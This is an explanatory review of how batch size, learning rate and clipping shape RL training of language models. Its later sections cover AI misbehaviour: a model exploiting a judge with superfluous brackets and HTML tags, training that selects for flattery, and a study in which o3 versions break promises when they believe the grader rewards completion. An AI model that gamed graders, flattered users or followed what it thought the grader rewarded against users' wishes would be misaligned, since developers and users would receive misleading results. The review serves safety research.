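A rollout is one answer that the model writes during training. A rollout batch contains all the answers that one version of the model writes before training updates it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, the model writes G answers to each of P prompts, so the rollout batch has P × G answers.

GRPO judges each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

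A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and solves it twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages the results over the batch. This makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

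Li and colleagues at Tencent tested whether batch size should be measured by the number of prompts or the total number of answers. Batches of 128 prompts with 8 answers each gave nearly the same learning curve as batches of 64 prompts with 16 answers each, so the total number of answers seems to be what matters.

### Equal scores up to a limit

The Tencent team then trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems, using 8 answers per prompt and 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch. They made one update per rollout batch and scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule. When they plotted accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition against the number of answers used, the curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts stayed within about one percentage point of each other. The curves for 2,048 and 4,096 prompts separated from the others. The table shows what some of these runs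 needed to reach about 77% accuracy on the same hardware.

| Prompts per batch | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

The team tested accuracy only at intervals, so the counts are approximate. Increasing the batch size saved time up to 1,024 prompts because the hardware is more efficient when it generates many answers at once.

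The curves may have separated because the derivation of the square-root rule assumes that noise dominates the batch gradient, and at the largest batches it apparently no longer did. When noise dominates, the gradient's length is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The measured length followed this pattern almost exactly up to 1,024 prompts, but from 2,048 to 4,096 it fell by only 18% instead of the expected 29%. The team adjusted only the learning rate, so retuning Adam's other settings might have kept the curves together at larger batch sizes.

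The limit also depends on the method and the task. With PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards, the curves matched for batches of 256 to 2,048 answers but diverged at 4,096. With GRPO, they still matched at 8,192.

The Tencent team acknowledge that models with matching curves may still differ. Two models with 77% accuracy could solve different problems or reach the same answers by different methods.

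### Slower progress with several updates per batch

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often split each batch of generated answers, called a rollout batch, into parts and update the model once on each part. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, tested the square-root rule in this setting by training a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. They used rollout batches of 512 to 8,192 answers and made eight updates per batch.

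Increasing the batch from 512 to 1,536 answers slowed learning per answer only a little, but larger batches slowed it more. The table shows how many answers training needed to reach 15% accuracy with batches of 4,096 and 512. Its last column gives the critical rollout batch, at which training needs roughly twice the minimum number of answers. Li, Quan and colleagues inferred it from several accuracy targets.

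| Learning rate for batches of 512 | Extra answers needed with batches of 4,096 | Critical rollout batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | 9,300 |
| 0.000005 | 72% | 4,000 |
| 0.00001 | 134% | 1,900 |

To explain the slowdown, they separate the consistent part of the weights' movement, which they call drift, from the random part. The calculation follows the derivation of the square-root rule. If b is the number of answers in one update, σ the size of the noise in a single answer's gradient and G the average gradient, then N answers produce

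total drift = (N/b) × η√b × G/σ = N × ηG/(σ√b)

The square-root rule keeps η/√b constant, so small and large batches produce the same drift from the same number of answers.

The same amount of drift produces less progress with larger batches, because the loss is curved. Each step improves the loss by less than the slope at its start predicts, and this shortfall grows with the square of the step's length. With a batch eight times as large, the same drift takes an eighth as many steps, so the average step is eight times as long and its shortfall is 64 times as large. Summed over all the steps, the shortfall is eight times as large. A higher learning rate lengthens the steps at every batch size, so the critical batch in the table falls as the learning rate rises.

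A lack of noise cannot explain this slowdown, because Li, Quan and colleagues estimated a gradient noise scale of more than 60,000 answers, while their updates used at most 1,024. When they made only one update per rollout batch, as the Tencent team had, batches of 4,096 still needed 23% to 43% more answers than batches of 512. The close agreement in the Tencent experiments may therefore not carry over to smaller models.

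### Collapse after a similar number of answers

After the first update on a rollout batch, the model differs from the version that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability under that earlier version. A safeguard called the ratio clip excludes a token from the update if its advantage is positive and this ratio is above an upper limit, here 1.28, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio is below a lower limit, here 0.8.

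When Li, Quan and colleagues removed the clip, training usually collapsed. They counted a run as collapsed when its accuracy fell below half its best value or, if that never happened, when its gradient norm jumped and stayed high. Runs with batches of 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80 updates, and a run with batches of 512 collapsed after 648. But all of them collapsed after a similar number of answers, between about 30,000 and 50,000.

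Their hypothesis is that a run collapses when its accumulated drift reaches some threshold D. Solving the drift formula for the number of answers gives

answers before collapse = D × σ√b / (ηG)

Under the square-root rule, √b/η is constant, so the batch size has no effect.

If random movement caused the collapse instead, the formula would be different. Adam's random scatter after k updates has a typical size of about √k × η, so it reaches D after D²/η² updates, which use

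answers before collapse = b × D²/η²

Under the square-root rule, b/η² is also constant, so the agreement between batch sizes fits both explanations equally well. Halving the learning rate at a fixed batch size could distinguish them, because it should double the number of answers before collapse if drift is the cause and quadruple it if noise is the cause.

Across 21 runs without the clip, halving the learning rate multiplied the number of answers by about 1.6. A statistical test rejected the noise formula but not the drift formula. The evidence favours drift, although the learning rate had a weaker effect than the drift formula predicts. Individual runs also varied widely. Of two runs with the same settings and batches of 4,096, one collapsed after about 30,000 answers and later recovered, while the other had not collapsed after 147,000.

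If drift causes collapse, averaging over more answers won't prevent it, because averaging removes noise but not a consistent push. In the experiments on training with the model's own answers, the loss of refusals also seemed to come from drift, since noise alone seemed to do little harm.

The clip helps large batches more than small ones. With it, batches of 512 lasted about twice as long before collapsing, and batches of 4,096 did not collapse within the budget of 98,000 answers at the learning rates set by the square-root rule. The longer steps taken with large batches push more tokens out of the permitted range, so the clip restrains them more. Li, Quan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small batches and switching to large ones before the predicted collapse. This schedule did almost as well as the best fixed batch size, and switching anywhere between 25,000 and 74,000 answers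 worked about equally well.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the grader instead of doing what its developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, trained on school mathematics problems with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge could see the correct solution, but the trained model still learned to get high scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Its scores from the judge rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell.

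The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. This keeps the model close to the kind of answers the grader scores accurately, but it also limits how much the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues instead try to steer training towards answers that the grader scores accurately, however far they are from the original model's answers.

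### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Their argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the squared length of the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights hardly lower the reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the model rarely produces two similar answers with very different rewards.
3. The true value of an answer changes only gradually between similar answers. A grader that gives similar answers very different rewards must therefore be wrong about them.

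The third step comes with a formula. A standard reward model estimates the chance that people prefer one answer to another as p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between their rewards. Consider pairs of similar answers whose true rewards differ by at most t, but whose rewards from the grader differ by more than K. If K is larger than t,

extra loss of the grader ≥ 2 × (p(K) − p(t))² × (share of such pairs)

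For example, if t is 0.1 and K is 2, people prefer the better answer at most 52% of the time, while the grader predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the grader's average loss is at least 0.025 higher than it could be. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

The proof of the second step assumes that answers are points in a continuous space, that the model samples them from a bell-shaped distribution with a fixed spread, and that the grader's reward changes smoothly. Text fits these assumptions poorly, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the distance between two texts is difficult. The third step is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The first step has the weakness that Dinh and colleagues pointed out for sharpness, since rescaling the weights can change the length of the gradient without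 changing any answer.

The argument also shows only that sharp differences in reward reveal errors, and a grader can be wrong without them. For example, a judge that overrates every confident answer would give similarly high scores to a wide range of wrong answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty does not exclude such flat but wrong optima and could even lead a model towards them, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

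### The gradient penalty compared with a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues apply the penalty in two steps, much as SAM does. They compute the gradient g of the loss, which here is the negative reward, and then the gradient g′ on the same answers after moving the weights uphill by ε × g, where SAM would move them by a fixed distance. The update uses

g + γ × (g′ − g)/ε

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the mathematics experiments, both γ and ε were 0.001, so the formula reduces to g′, as in SAM. The extra computation is small compared with the cost of generating answers. In one experiment, the model took 7.4 seconds to write the answers for an update, and the penalty raised the time for the update itself from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

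The table compares training with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with the gradient penalty. The figures for everyday instructions are how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, and those for mathematics are the share of correct answers on test problems.

| Task and grader | Weights | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
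| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

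The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its advantage over the KL penalty was generally largest with the judge model, which was the easiest grader to exploit. Without a penalty, the larger mathematics model learned to exploit the judge so well that its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

Some of the advantage may come from tuning. In the mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues reused the strengths of both penalties from earlier experiments, but used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty. They tuned the strength of each penalty for the instruction tasks. However, GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the win rates would not reveal whether a model had exploited GPT-4.1 Nano's own errors.

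The penalty also helped when the rules contained no obvious error. On a harder set of math problems, a model without a penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after 250 updates, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The differences are small, but an average score can hide this kind of decline on difficult questions.

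A separate experiment supports the link between flatness and accurate rewards. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, using a KL penalty against the original model, which they periodically replaced with the current one. Between replacements, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, so did the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error. All three could have fallen because training was converging, so the correlation does not show that flatness made the reward model more accurate.

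### Whether larger batches should lead to more hacking

If large batches produce sharper optima, and sharp optima encourage reward hacking, large batches should lead to more hacking. Ackermann and colleagues did not test this prediction in their gradient penalty experiments, because they compared penalties rather than batch sizes. Most of the experiments in the table used 256 answers per batch.

Testing the prediction also requires separating gradient noise from the true gradient G, which the penalty is meant to shorten. An experimenter can measure only the gradient g of a batch. As in the derivation of the implicit penalty, its average squared length is |G|² plus a noise term that shrinks as the batch grows. In the Tencent experiments, the measured gradient was nearly three quarters shorter with batches of 1,024 prompts than with batches of 64, as expected from averaging out noise. A short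 gradient in a large-batch run is therefore not evidence of a flat optimum. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient lengthen as hacking began, but a developer who uses this as a warning should compare only measurements taken at the same batch size.

The explicit penalty depends on batch size for the same reason. It computes both gradients from the same batch, so it effectively penalizes the squared length of g rather than G. If the noise scale were 60,000 answers, as in the *Two Clocks* experiments, noise would account for more than 99% of that squared length in a batch of 256. The penalty would then mostly discourage solutions in which different answers push the weights in different directions. Using larger batches with the same γ would weaken this effect.

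Ordinary batch training has an implicit penalty of a similar form, but the derivation of that penalty assumes SGD and repeated passes over fixed data. GRPO usually uses Adam and generates new answers as the model changes, so the derivation doesn't give reliable predictions for it.

At a fixed learning rate, a larger batch moves the weights less per answer, so the model may hack less simply because it has learned less. Under the square-root rule, the weights drift just as far per answer whatever the batch size, so the push towards exploiting the grader should also stay the same. Larger batches then need more answers to reach a given score. If hacking depends on drift, as collapse seems to, a large-batch model would be closer to hacking than a small-batch model with the same score, but not closer than one trained on the same number of answers.

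Larger batches might instead delay the spread of a rare exploit, just as they slow useful learning. Once an update makes an exploit more common, more of the next answers contain it, and the next update strengthens it further. This cycle has fewer chances to repeat when batches are larger. A run of 98,304 answers has 192 rounds of generation with rollout batches of 512 but only 12 with batches of 8,192.

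A larger batch averages out a grader's random errors but not a consistent bias toward extra brackets. The same distinction mattered for wrong labels and shortcuts in image classifiers.

A direct test would train the same model against an exploitable judge at several batch sizes, with a tuned learning rate for each. It would need to compare true accuracy both at equal judge scores and at equal numbers of answers, because the two comparisons could differ.

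### Traits that the reward does not target

RL can also change traits that the developers never meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates changes in a population's traits to differences in reproduction. For a language model, the population is the set of possible answers, and an update changes how likely each one is. If the update multiplies an answer's probability by w, where w averages 1 over all answers, then

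change in a trait's average = covariance of w and the trait

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader does not score flattery, but 52% of the flattering answers receive the reward, compared with 48% of the others. An update that multiplies the probability of rewarded answers by 1.1 and of unrewarded ones by 0.9 raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 50.2%. Many such updates could make flattery much more common. Soubki and colleagues found that their equation for estimating changes in traits closely matched the changes in language models trained with GRPO.

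The covariance in the equation is taken over all possible answers, so it does not depend on batch size, but each batch estimates it from only a sample. In this example, the true covariance between flattery and reward is 0.01, and chance alone shifts the measured covariance by about 0.011 in a batch of 512 answers and 0.003 in a batch of 8,192. A single small batch can therefore easily reduce flattery even though the true covariance is positive.

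These accidents matter less over a whole run, because the square-root rule keeps both the average movement and the random scatter per answer about the same. So, to a first approximation, a larger batch with a suitably higher learning rate should not change how strongly training selects for a trait or how much the trait varies by chance.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL, to find out which ones produce misaligned traits.

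One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that required breaking a promise.

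A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the later version's behaviour was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. This comparison concerns the amount of RL rather than the batch size, but the amount of RL can confound experiments on batch size. At equal numbers of updates, a large-batch model has trained on more answers, and it could be more reward-seeking for that reason alone.

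The increase may not be a general result of RL. The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce the increase. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL.
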